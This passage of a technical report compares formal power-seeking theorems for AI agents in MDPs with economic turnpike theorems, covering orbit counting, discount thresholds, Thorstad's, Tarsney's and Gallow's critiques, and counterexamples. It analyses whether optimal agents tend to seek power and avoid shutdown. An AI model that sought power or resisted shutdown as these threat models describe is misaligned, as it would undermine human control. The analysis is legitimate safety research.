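The same count, worked out for this report, applies whenever the environment is deterministic and the agent has the same m actions at each of T steps. Each first action then begins mᵀ⁻¹ histories, even if it leads to a dead end, as long as histories record what the agent does there. Suppose the agent in the five-state MDP has two buttons in every state, though neither has any effect at the dead end. In a ten-move plan, left and right can each be followed by 512 sequences of button presses. Across an orbit of rewards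 for whole histories, left and right are optimal equally often, so instrumental convergence disappears.

Convergence can still hold when rewards depend on actions. If each pair of a state and a button has its own reward, an average-reward agent can settle on any of four pairs by going right and on two by going left, so right keeps its two-to-one majority. Right also keeps this majority in long plans if the reward applies to the final state, or to a history that records only the states visited and in which the agent stays at north or south once it arrives.

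Turner and Tadepalli note that a decision rule that people can retarget only among immediate actions seems less concerning than one they can retarget among final outcomes, but also less useful in practice. People generally want an agent to achieve a result, such as a clean room, not to perform a particular sequence of movements. This is a reason to expect rewards over outcomes, but it comes from how people use agents, not from the counting theorem.

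Arbitrary rewards for whole histories are even more of a problem for the turnpike theorem. Any plan, however far it strays from the turnpike, is the unique best plan for someone who values only that plan, so no turnpike theorem can hold for every such target. Radner avoids this by letting planners value only final stocks, and the later growth models avoid it by summing a fixed utility function over periods.

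### From a count to a prediction

The power-seeking theorem gives a probability only if we choose how much weight to give each reward function. With equal weights, an average-reward agent in the five-state MDP strictly prefers right with probability 12/20. If all the weight is on the six assignments that favour left, the probability is zero. A statement that holds for every target in a class has probability 1 under any distribution over that class, so we don't need to choose weights.

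Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on equal weights. They argue that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorem's conditions. They note that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may still be hard to specify members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't establish how hard this is, since it doesn't model designers or training.

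David Thorstad makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent maximises its own reward function and not a permutation of it, so he calls the permutations "motivationally inert". We could infer behaviour from the count only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted goals. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If blackmail (−150) and murder (−500) are added as options, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but adding them doesn't make him much more likely to have become a criminal. He expects the same to hold for a superintelligent agent with some capacity for moral learning and reasonable training.

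Given this objection, we can't infer the probability of a goal directly from the size of a majority. It doesn't follow that goals favouring shutdown are likely, because that also depends on how training works. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection by considering only goals compatible with training, but they still rely on weighting those goals equally.

Tarsney offers a more limited defence. His symmetric distributions describe what we can expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random. He also argues that exact majorities matter little for catastrophic risk, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying.

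Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how we divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and the theorem then favours entering it. Either agents would mostly go to Dreamland, which would easily solve the problem, or they would regard its states as more or less alike, which would make counting states a poor guide to what they do.

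A small version, worked out here, replaces the dead end in the five-state MDP with three dead ends. An average-reward agent now has three states where it can stay on the left and two on the right. If all five have different rewards, left is better in three fifths of the arrangements, whereas right was better in two thirds before. If we require the three new states to have equal rewards, they count as one, and right is again better in most arrangements. The result therefore depends on which states we allow to have different rewards, and whoever builds the model makes that choice.

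### Choices that no count can rank

Even when all outcomes are treated alike, which of two choices is more likely can depend on the distribution. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees can predict which of two an agent is more likely to choose under every distribution he allows. His construction with four outcomes compares two choices. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the remaining three a probability of 1/3. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

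| Utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please tries to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please tries to raise its chance of the one good outcome. Each row describes a whole orbit, because the preferred choice stays the same whichever outcome is the exception. All four members of the first orbit therefore favour one choice, and all four members of the second favour the other. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" requires the same choice to be favoured in every orbit, so neither choice ranks above the other.

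Tarsney thinks this limits what we can predict about agents in a world with many competing powers, where gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because the set of lotteries it makes available contains every other set. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so he considers the results more informative about agents with a good chance of obtaining it. These agents might still decline it if obtaining it required large sacrifices or if their prospects were already good.

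Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires and finds biases in rational choice, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires. An invented example shows how the first can arise. An agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. If the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, there are 24 arrangements. A is the best choice in 8, B in 8 and the coin flip in only 4, with ties in the other 4. The coin flip is best less often because averaging two outcomes makes an extreme value less likely.

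This bias can work against keeping options open. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow notes that a choice with more later options is favoured because it is part of more contingency plans, but disfavoured because it is less predictable. He does not know which effect is stronger in general. He also invites critics of his way of spreading probability over desires to propose another, and equal weights raise the same difficulty.

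### Objections to a theorem without weights

Most of these difficulties do not affect the turnpike theorem. It needs no distribution over targets, so there are no weights to dispute. Thorstad's complaint about permutations does not apply, because the theorem covers the planner's actual target if that target is in the class. The theorem's bound also does not depend on how finely we divide the alternatives. Listing the corn-heavy activity a hundred times under different names leaves the growth factor, the support prices and the von Neumann ray unchanged, and therefore the bound too.

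A theorem about every target in a class still leaves open whether an agent is likely to have a target in that class. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Radner's theorem does not cover a planner with similar scruples about how an economy grows, because that planner cares about the path as well as the final stocks. The power-seeking theorem can include such scruples if they concern states, but they are then part of the reward function whose probability is in dispute.

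Thorstad's remaining objection applies to both theorems. He distinguishes the claim that some means would help with many goals from the much stronger claim that agents would pursue those means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent might want POWER to benefit people. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, a turnpike theorem can establish that planners with different targets all accumulate stocks in nearly the same proportions, but whether this harms anyone depends on facts outside the model, such as whether other people need the corn.

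## What long horizons, patience and irreversible choices do

The turnpike bound does not grow with the length of the plan, so the periods it allows off the turnpike are a smaller share of a longer plan. In the second corn and tools economy, the limit is six fully unbalanced periods, which is 60% of a ten-period plan but only 0.6% of a thousand-period plan.

The power-seeking results do not depend on the length of the horizon in this way. Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount factor, and nothing that happens before the agent reaches its final pattern affects Theorem 6.13.

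### Patience and the advantage of having options

For a very impatient agent, Proposition 6.9 may guarantee no more than a tie. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that all actions in a deterministic MDP become equally likely to be optimal as γ approaches 0, if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In that limit, only the next state's reward affects the choice, and each possible next state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

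The five-state MDP shows how the advantage grows with patience. Suppose each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Going left is better if the dead end's reward exceeds

(1 − γ) × (junction's reward) + γ × (better of north and south).

The junction's reward averages ½, and the better of the north and south rewards averages ⅔. A calculation made for this report gives a probability of ½ + γ/6 that going right is better. The probability rises from 0.5 as γ approaches 0 to about 0.58 at γ = 0.5, 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and ⅔ as γ approaches 1. This steady rise depends on the uniform distribution. With the rewards −1, −3, −9, −27 and −81 from the earlier section, going left is better at γ = ½ for most ways of assigning the rewards to the states.

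The dissertation also identifies deterministic environments in which patience makes no difference. If no option is dominated and no reward function's optimal policy changes with γ, all actions are equally likely to be optimal at every discount factor, again with independent draws, because the probabilities must stay where they were near γ = 0. In deterministic environments without dominated options, having more options is therefore an advantage only if some agents act differently when they become more patient.

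### A growth advantage against a majority of options

In an invented example, a planner has one seed and must plant it in sector X or sector Y. Sector X produces good 1. Sector Y produces a crop that the planner can turn into either good 2 or good 3 at the end. The planner's target assigns the weights 3, 2 and 1 to the three goods in some order, so there are six possible targets.

If both sectors double the crop each period, the planner chooses Y unless good 1 has weight 3. The planner therefore chooses Y for four of the six targets, however long the plan is.

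Now suppose X multiplies the crop by 2.1 each period and Y still multiplies it by 2. After T periods, X has produced 1.05ᵀ times as much as Y. Each row of the table covers two targets.

| Weight on good 1 | Higher weight among goods 2 and 3 | Plans for which Y is better | Plans for which X is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | None | All |
| 2 | 3 | Up to 8 periods | 9 periods or more |
| 1 | 3 | Up to 22 periods | 23 periods or more |

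So Y is better for four of the six targets in short plans. Because of its 5% growth advantage, X is better for four of the six in plans of 9 to 22 periods, and for all six in plans of 23 periods or more.

The turnpike inequality also gives 22. For a planner who gives good 1 a weight of 1, Y can match X only if 3 × 2ᵀ is at least 2.1ᵀ. This requires (2/2.1)ᵀ to be at least ⅓, which holds up to T = 22. Because the planner cannot move the crop between sectors, each plan is off the turnpike either in every period or in none.

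Giving Y more options delays this outcome but does not prevent it. Suppose Y can end as any of 99 goods, and the weights are the numbers from 1 to 100 in some order. In a one-period plan, 95% of the permutations of these weights favour Y. A majority favour X when the plan has at least 15 periods, and all of them do when it has at least 95.

These results do not contradict the power-seeking theorem, because the permutations apply to the values of goods rather than to the rewards of final states. Swapping goods 1 and 2 turns the result of choosing X into 2.1ᵀ units of good 2, which Y cannot produce. Y's options therefore contain no copy of X's. If the three final states could have arbitrary rewards, Y would keep its two-to-one majority at every horizon.

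The agreement at 23 periods also depends on the range of the weights. For a plan of any length, some planner values good 2 so much more than good 1 that Y is better. The target-free bound from the earlier section does not apply, because the turnpike stock contains neither good 2 nor good 3.

If the planner could trade goods at the end, X would become the best choice for all six targets at a shorter horizon. If two units of good 1 can be exchanged for one unit of good 2 or good 3, X is best for all six at horizons of 15 periods or more. If the exchange is one for one, X is best at every horizon, because it then gives the planner more of whichever good it wants.

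### How discounting weakens value losses

Discounting makes no difference to a planner who values only the stocks at a fixed final date, since it multiplies the value of every plan by the same γᵀ. It does affect planners who add up utility from consumption over time.

Patience, measured by the discount factor γ, affects where the turnpike lies. Suppose a farmer who plants k units of seed harvests 2√k units, and the farmer's utility is the logarithm of the amount eaten. The best policy is to replant a share γ/2 of every harvest, so the amount planted goes from k to γ√k and approaches γ² from any positive start. A farmer with γ = 0.9 ends up planting 0.81 units, and one with γ = 0.5 plants 0.25, although planting 1 unit would allow the most consumption in a steady state.

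In this one-good example, the farmer approaches a turnpike at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Economies with several goods are harder, because discounting weakens the value-loss argument itself. Let u\* be the utility per period at the turnpike stocks k\*, and q the support prices. In any feasible period that starts with stocks k and ends with k′,

u + q·k′ − (1/γ) q·k ≤ u\* + q·k\* − (1/γ) q·k\*.

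The factor 1/γ charges interest on the stocks in use. Let ℓₜ be the value loss in period t, meaning the amount by which the left side falls short of the right. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up an endless plan cancels the prices of all intermediate stocks. If the optimal plan does at least as well as a comparison path that reaches k\* and stays there, the result is

γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + γ³ℓ₃ + … ≤ B,

where B combines the value of any extra starting stocks with the utility lost on the way to k\*.

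Without discounting, a loss of at least d in every period off the turnpike would limit the number of these periods to B/d. With discounting, a plan that is off the turnpike forever may have a total loss of only dγ/(1 − γ), which is finite. The inequality rules out such a plan only if this total exceeds B, or equivalently if

γ > B/(B + d).

For illustration, take B = 10 and d = 1, and hold them fixed although both usually change with γ.

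| Discount factor | Total loss from staying off forever | Longest possible initial stretch off the turnpike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | 24 periods |
| 0.95 | 19 | 14 periods |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 periods |

Even at γ = 0.95, the inequality barely restricts later departures. A loss of 1 in period 100 is discounted to about 0.006, so the planner could visit the turnpike once and then leave it permanently without violating the bound.

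### Turnpike theorems for patient planners

In 1976, Scheinkman's *On optimal steady states of n-sector growth models when utility is discounted* showed that the turnpike theorem still holds for discount factors close enough to 1, as did David Cass and Karl Shell in the same year. Scheinkman first proved that the optimal path must come close to the turnpike at least once, and then that a path which comes close enough stays nearby and converges to it.

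We can limit later departures by restarting the comparison in a later period, because the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from wherever it starts. A loss in period 100 counts almost fully in a comparison that starts in period 99. If the stocks in period 99 are close to k\*, moving to k\* causes little loss and B is small, which limits how far the plan can then depart from k\*.

In the 1980s, Lionel McKenzie used a measure that does not need to discount losses back to the start. It combines two sets of prices, the turnpike's support prices q and the prices qₜ that support the optimal path at date t:

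Lₜ = (qₜ − q)·(kₜ − k\*).

Lₜ is never positive. With one good, the reason is that a path with more of the good than the turnpike places a lower value on an extra unit of it. McKenzie then evaluated each path at the other path's prices. Neither can make a profit at those prices, and adding the two conditions gives

Lₜ₊₁ ≥ Lₜ/γ + d

for every period in which the path is outside the tolerance.

If γ is 1, L rises by at least d in each such period, so the path must come within the tolerance before L becomes positive. If γ is below 1, dividing the negative number Lₜ by γ lowers it, and d has to outweigh this decrease. Suppose L starts at −10 and d is 1. At γ = 0.95, L must be at least −9.53 after one period and positive after 15 periods outside the tolerance. At γ = 0.9, the lower limit falls to −10.11 after one period and keeps falling, so no contradiction arises.

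The threshold is again γ = 10/11. In general, McKenzie's inequality implies that the path must move towards the turnpike when γ exceeds |L₀|/(|L₀| + d), which has the same form as the threshold B/(B + d). Each threshold depends on the size of a loss that recurs every period, d, relative to a single fixed amount, |L₀| or B.

McKenzie's result is that, for any chosen distance, the optimal path eventually stays within that distance of the turnpike if γ is near enough to 1 and certain conditions make the loss d and the support prices behave uniformly. The path may still cycle inside that distance, and a smaller distance requires a γ closer to 1. If the utility function is also strictly curved near the turnpike, the path converges to the turnpike. These results don't cover strong discounting, which allows almost arbitrary dynamics (see the next section).

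The same restriction appears when many households trade and no planner sets the path. In *The Competitive Equilibrium Turnpike*, McKenzie (1994) returned to a claim he had earlier made without proof: if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the turnpike theorem for optimal growth and the theorem that a competitive equilibrium exists together give a turnpike theorem for competitive equilibria.

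### A discount threshold for the average-reward theorem

Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend Theorem 6.13 to values of γ slightly below 1. They show, however, that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. This continuity result does not establish which action is optimal or how close to 1 γ must be.

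Comparing a recurring loss with a fixed loss answers both questions in a simple class of environments. The derivation below is this report's own. Take a deterministic MDP in which the agent always reaches a final state, where it stays forever, within H steps, and there are no other cycles. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let a be the reward of the best final state the agent can reach, and suppose every other reachable final state gives at most a − g.

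Multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. In the worst case, the agent gets nothing on the way to the best final state and arrives at step H. That route is still worth at least γᴴa. A route to any other final state is worth at most

(1 − γᴴ) + γᴴ(a − g),

which assumes a reward of 1 at every step before step H. The best final state is therefore the right choice whenever

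γᴴ(1 + g) > 1.

| Steps to a final state, H | Threshold for g = 0.1 | Threshold for g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.9905 | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 0.99905 | 0.99990 |

When g is small, the condition is roughly 1 − γ < g/H. Doubling the route length H or halving the gap g therefore requires the agent to be about twice as patient.

The threshold is slightly higher than necessary, because every route collects the same reward in the shared starting state. Leaving out that reward replaces H with H − 1, which lowers the threshold for H = 10 and g = 0.1 from 0.9905 to 0.9895. A long enough finite plan without discounting has the same effect as a discount factor above the threshold, and a similar calculation shows that 100 or more steps are enough for H = 10 and g = 0.1.

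### Why the threshold needs a gap

Carrying the majority in Theorem 6.13 over to a discounted agent requires the condition to hold for every reward function in the orbit. Under some permutation, the two best final states will have the two rewards that are closest together. So all the rewards must be different, and g must be the smallest difference between any two of them. The discounted agent then ends in the same final state as the average-reward agent under every permutation, so the majority is the same for both.

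In the five-state MDP, H is 2. If the rewards are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 in some order, g is ¼ and the improved condition requires γ to be above 0.8, although anything above 0.75 is enough in this case. With γ that high, right is better in 80 of the 120 arrangements and left in 40, as for an average-reward agent. At γ = ½, right is better in only 62 and left in 42, with 16 ties.

With the rewards −1, −3, −9, −27 and −81, the agent must be much more patient. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these rewards have a smallest difference of 0.025, so the improved condition requires γ to be above about 0.976. The exact threshold, 0.975, comes from the arrangement that gives −1 to north, −3 to the dead end and −81 to the junction, where the agent has to accept one very bad step to gain 2 at every later step. Above the threshold, the 70-to-50 majority for left becomes an 80-to-40 majority for right.

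No single discount factor below 1 works for every orbit. If we replace the powers of 3 in this list with powers of a number K larger than 1/(1 − γ), then for γ of at least ½ the worst reward on the right-hand route determines the comparison, and left again has a majority of 70 to 50. At γ = 0.99, powers of 101 are enough. Theorem 6.13 therefore cannot hold for all reward functions at any fixed γ below 1 in this MDP, and some assumption such as the gap is necessary.

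*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that each reward function's optimal policies change only finitely many times as γ rises, so they eventually settle. But no γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function's optimal policies to have settled, as a four-state example shows. The agent chooses between a nearby state and a more distant one with a reward of 1. If the nearby state's reward is between γ and 1, the agent prefers it, but would choose the distant state if γ were close enough to 1.

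A gap is unnecessary for some kinds of reward. If an agent in a deterministic environment gets a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, its best plan at every γ strictly between 0 and 1 is to take the shortest route to that state, and to return as quickly as possible if it cannot stay.

The derivation above also assumes that the agent ends up staying in a single state. In a longer cycle, the order of the rewards affects their discounted value, so the bound would need another term. If moves involve chance, the agent may not be guaranteed to reach its final state within any fixed number of steps.

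### A route to the turnpike

The fixed amount B in the turnpike argument exists only if the economy can reach the turnpike. When planners care about consumption, proofs often rely on a 1967 lemma by David Gale, which states that the economy can move from any expansible stock to any other in a finite number of periods. A stock is expansible if the economy can use it to produce more of every good by the end of the period.

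The idea is to change the mix of production gradually. Suppose one plan starts with four units of corn and one tool, and another starts with one unit of corn and four tools. Each plan can add at least half a unit of each good per period. If the technology lets the planner combine the plans in any proportion, the planner can start with the corn-rich plan and shift a sixth of production to the tool-rich plan each period. Each shift requires half an extra tool, which the previous period's growth supplies, and the planner discards surplus corn. After six periods the economy has one unit of corn and four tools.

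With this route, the comparison path has a finite loss that does not grow with the length of the plan. The two-sector example has such a route only at the start. Once the planner has planted the seed in Y, the economy contains no good 1 and cannot produce any, so the planner can no longer use sector X. The faster growth of X then has no effect on the best plan, whatever the horizon.

In an MDP, the corresponding condition is that the agent can travel between states. Suppose it can reach state s from state s′ in at most m steps with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c. At worst, an agent at s′ collects b on each step of the journey and then does as well as an agent that started at s. So starting at s rather than s′ is worth at most m(c − b) more, however patient the agent is. Gale's lemma similarly bounds the loss from having the wrong stocks.

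### Reversible moves and POWER

The same bound makes differences in POWER small when moves are reversible. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues concerns two states that the agent can move between in one step with certainty. If rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

The proof takes s to be the state with more POWER. From s′, the agent can move to s, which gives a reward of at least b, and then act as it would have done from there. Therefore

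POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s, γ).

Rearranging shows that the difference is at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s, γ) − b). Since POWER cannot exceed the highest possible reward, this is at most (1 − γ)(c − b).

In the earlier example, the state where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. Its neighbour, where the agent cannot stay, has a POWER of about 0.579 (calculated for this report). The difference of 0.009 is well within the bound of 0.1, and both values approach 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

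If each state can be reached from the other in at most m steps, repeating the argument for each step replaces 1 − γ with 1 − γᵐ. For states ten steps apart and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the difference is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

An irreversible choice can make a difference that remains however patient the agent is. In the earlier examples with uniform rewards, a terminal state has ⅙ less POWER than a state with two permanent options, at every discount factor. When actions are irreversible, Turner and colleagues expect it to be reasonably common for two actions to lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. In such cases, the action that Theorem 6.13 favours also tends to give more POWER at γ = 1.

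The dissertation proves that if every state is reachable from every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. In a deterministic environment, POWER at γ = 1 can never rise as the agent moves, because the agent could already plan at the start to do anything it can do later, and the steps taken to get there don't affect average reward. If rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, POWER falls exactly when a non-dominated long-run pattern goes out of reach. In a stochastic environment, POWER can also rise, since a random move may take the agent to a state with more or less POWER than the average.

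POWER at γ = 1 includes everything the agent can eventually reach, so it does not distinguish an agent that has resources from one that is certain to be able to get them. In the corn and tools economy, a planner has more goods after ten periods of growth than at the start, and can produce more in the next period, but the starting stocks already gave the planner the option of growing. For γ below 1, having the resources now can matter, because acquiring them takes time.

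Suppose we add a road to the five-state MDP from the dead end on the left back to the start, while north and south remain permanent. An agent that goes left can now return and choose north or south later, but one that goes right can never go back. At γ = 1 with independent uniform rewards, the junction still has a POWER of ⅔, while the former dead end has at least ¾. Because the agent can undo the move left, that move now leads to more POWER, even though a patient agent that wants to end up in north or south will still go right.

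## Which counterexamples and techniques carry across

The turnpike proof relies on recurring losses and the power-seeking proof relies on symmetry, so a counterexample to one theorem does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Flat technologies

Radner assumes that every mix of activities off the von Neumann ray makes a loss, but many realistic technologies violate this. The von Neumann facet is the set of activities that break even at the support prices. When separate industries produce different goods, each industry in use breaks even on its own, so the facet contains mixes that are off the ray. Truman Bewley pointed out in 1982 that machines also flatten the technology, because any number of machines this year becomes the same number of older machines next year.

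In an invented economy, one industry turns a unit of corn into two tools, and another turns a tool into two units of corn. At equal prices both double the value of their inputs, so α is 2 and every mix breaks even. The ray has equal amounts of the two goods. An economy that starts with three units of corn and one tool has two units of corn and six tools after one period, and twelve units of corn and four tools after two. The ratio of corn to tools alternates between 3:1 and 1:3 forever. A planner who values the total number of goods should accept this, because throwing away the surplus corn to get onto the ray would halve the final total. The best plan is therefore off the ray in every period. Radner's inequality doesn't rule this out, because the periods off the ray cause no loss and δ is 1.

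The value-loss argument still limits the time spent away from the facet. McKenzie's theorems extend this to the ray only if the facet is stable, meaning that paths that stay on it converge to the ray. Even then, they limit the time off the ray only to a chosen fraction of a long plan, not to a fixed number of periods. For planners who value consumption, William Brock proved in 1970 that even with an unstable facet, the average stock over time approaches the stock on the best stationary path if that path is unique. The swings between corn and tools average out in a similar way.

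This failure carries over to turnpike theorems for MDPs. Zero-loss actions play the role of the facet, and the loss bound does not determine which of them an agent uses. The example with two equally good mills and the periodic two-room example both depend on this.

The power-seeking theorem still holds under flatness, because it doesn't require strict losses and flatness only adds ties. Suppose the five rewards in the five-state MDP are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Of the ten distinct assignments in the orbit, going right is better for an average-reward agent in four, going left is better in one, and the two tie in five, so going right is still better more often than going left.

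### Increasing returns

Turnpike theorems usually assume that returns are constant or diminishing. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba, 1978) studies a one-good economy in which returns first rise and then fall. *A Complete Characterization of Optimal Growth Paths in an Aggregated Model* (Dechert and Nishimura, 2012; first published in 1983) treats the same kind of production function in discrete time. If the planner is patient enough for a positive steady state to be optimal, there is a critical capital stock. Optimal paths that start above it approach the positive steady state, while those that start below it run capital down to zero.

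A simplified farm, invented for this report, has such a threshold. The farmer can plant 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 bags of seed, which yield 0, 2, 5, 9 or 10 bags at the next harvest. Utility is the number of bags eaten. The farmer can plant 3 bags and eat 6 every period, or eat the whole harvest now and have nothing afterwards.

| Bags already planted | Eat the next harvest | Build up to three bags, γ = 0.35 | Build up to three bags, γ = 0.4 |
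|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.23 | 6.00 |

At γ = 0.35, a farmer who starts with one bag gives up farming, while one who starts with two bags and has the same technology and goal builds a lasting farm. At γ = 0.4 both build up. For the general model, *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2011) proves that the critical stock, the threshold between these two outcomes, falls continuously as the discount factor rises. An arbitrarily small change in patience therefore changes the long-run outcome only if the economy is exactly at the critical stock. The lower long-run stock need not be zero. *Critical capital stock in a continuous-time growth model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2025) describes thresholds between a lower and a higher optimal steady state.

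An MDP can have the same kind of threshold. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2, but the agent receives −5 in the step when it crosses. An agent in the poorer room stays there forever if γ is below 6/7 and crosses if γ is higher. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) notes that if a planner can steer between any two states, two long-run optimal equilibria can coexist without discounting only if they are equally good. Discounting allows unequal ones to coexist.

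Theorems stated from a given state are unaffected. Shapiro's theorem applies to each room separately. The power-seeking theorems compare actions available in one state, so their conditions must be checked again if the agent is moved to another state. But agents with the same goal may end up in different places, depending on where they start. Control theorists therefore restrict their claims. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey, gives a theorem in which the distance from the turnpike shrinks exponentially, but only for paths near a particular turnpike. The global version needs further assumptions, including that the best stationary point and the best path are both unique.

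### Almost any path can be optimal for some planner

Heavy discounting can make optimal paths chaotic, as well as create several destinations. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986) prove in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* that any twice differentiable rule for moving from one stock to the next, including a chaotic one, is optimal in some growth model with a small enough discount factor.

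A short construction, worked out here, shows how this is possible. Let x be the stock at the start of a period and y the stock at the end, both between 0 and 1. To make the rule y = F(x) optimal, choose a function v and let utility be

u(x, y) = v(x) − γv(y) − (y − F(x))².

In the discounted sum over an endless plan, each −γv(y) cancels the next period's v(x). The total is v(x₀) minus the discounted penalties for departing from F, so following F exactly is optimal.

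So far this works for any γ. The hard part is making u a sensible utility function, which should rise with the starting stock, fall with the stock left over, and be concave (so that mixing two plans is never worse than the average of the two). A concave v makes the term −γv(y) convex, and more so as γ grows. For the chaotic rule F(x) = 4x(1 − x), the choice v(x) = 48x − 8x² meets all three requirements at γ = 1/24. An optimal path from 0.3 then goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32. After the same six steps, a path from 0.301 is at 0.26. Neither path settles down, and the gap between them keeps changing.

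A single planner that doesn't approach a steady state refutes the claim that every planner in the class does. It doesn't refute a claim about most planners, because Boldrin and Montrucchio show that utility functions producing such planners exist, but not how common they are. To refute a majority claim like Turner and colleagues', we would need an orbit in which the exceptions outnumber the rest.

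Such an orbit exists for one version of the power-seeking theorem. In the five-state MDP, for any fixed discount factor below 1, rewards with large enough ratios between them reverse the average-reward majority. This does not affect Proposition 6.9, which holds at every discount factor.

Counting over utility functions is also a problem in a growth model because permuting the utilities of different pairs of starting and final stocks generally destroys concavity, so most members of the orbit fall outside the class that economists study. An MDP with rewards for state-action pairs requires nothing like concavity, and the analogue of Boldrin and Montrucchio's result is trivial. Any policy is optimal at any discount factor if the reward is 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action.

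### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions. Appendix B of Turner and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while going northeast leads to a state with POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

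The following layout reproduces all four numbers. North leads to a lodge, where the agent can stay or move on to a crossroads. Northeast leads straight to the crossroads. From there the agent must go to one of two towns and remain. An agent at the lodge can therefore settle permanently in any of three places (the lodge or either town), and an agent at the crossroads only in the two towns.

Each of the three homes has the highest reward with probability 1/3. If the lodge is best, the agent goes north. If a town is best, going through the lodge delays the agent's arrival by a step. By a calculation made for this report, when the lodge is best, going north gains an average of 1/4 at every step from the time the agent would otherwise have reached a town. When a town is best, going north loses an average of 3/8, once. North has the higher average value because its advantage, though less frequent,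 lasts forever. Turner and colleagues distinguish the mean, which determines POWER, from something closer to the median, which determines how often an action is optimal.

The same distinction matters for p·z, the value of stocks z at support prices p. This value is proportional to an average over planners, so it does not measure usefulness to every planner. Suppose each planner values only one good, and the share of planners who value each good is proportional to its support price. The average value of z to these planners is then p·z divided by the sum of the prices. A higher average need not mean that more planners are better off. If there are three goods, each with a price of 1, stocks of (12, 1, 1) are worth 14 and stocks of (3, 3, 3) are worth 9, but two thirds of the planners prefer the second.

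These weights also come from the technology alone, so they have nothing to do with how common each kind of planner is.

Support prices can rank two stocks wrongly even when all planners agree which is better. In the second corn and tools economy, ten units of corn and one tool are worth 11, while four of each are worth 8. Every activity needs matched pairs of corn and tools, so with at least one period left, any planner in Radner's class can do four times as well with the second stock. Support prices are reliable for comparing stocks in the same proportions, since the larger stock is better under every homogeneous target. They cannot rank all stocks for all planners, which parallels the result on decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*.

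None of this invalidates the turnpike proof, which uses p·z as an upper bound on the planner's own valuation and does not assume that a planner prefers the stock with the higher price.

### Can nearly matching options replace exact copies?

Irregular randomness can destroy an exact copy of an option set, as a 1% chance of ending in the dead end did in the earlier variant. The turnpike proof tolerates changes of this size. Suppose the tool-heavy activity in the second corn and tools economy produces 3.01 tools instead of 3. This breaks the symmetry between corn and tools, but the activity still turns inputs worth 2 into goods worth only 3.61, so it still makes a loss at the same prices. The von Neumann ray and the limit of six fully unbalanced periods stay the same. Keeler's result for changing technologies also relies on curvature, not symmetry.

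Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" option sets to future work. A natural conjecture is that an action is still optimal for most reward functions if its options contain a near copy of the alternatives. The argument below, worked out for this report, gives a partial answer by measuring losses. It covers an average-reward agent with two actions.

Suppose that after a swap φ, every long-run distribution available after a′ has a partner after a, and that the absolute differences between the two, added up over all states, come to at most ε. Write span(r) for the highest reward minus the lowest. Partners then differ in average reward by at most η = ε × span(r)/2, so the inequalities in the matching argument become

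V_a′(r) ≤ V_a(φr) + η and V_a′(φr) ≤ V_a(r) + η.

If r favours a′ by more than 2η, combining these shows that φr strictly favours a. Different reward functions have different partners, as before, so the members of an orbit that favour a′ by more than ε × span(r) cannot outnumber those that favour a. Therefore, a is within ε × span(r) of optimal for at least half of each orbit.

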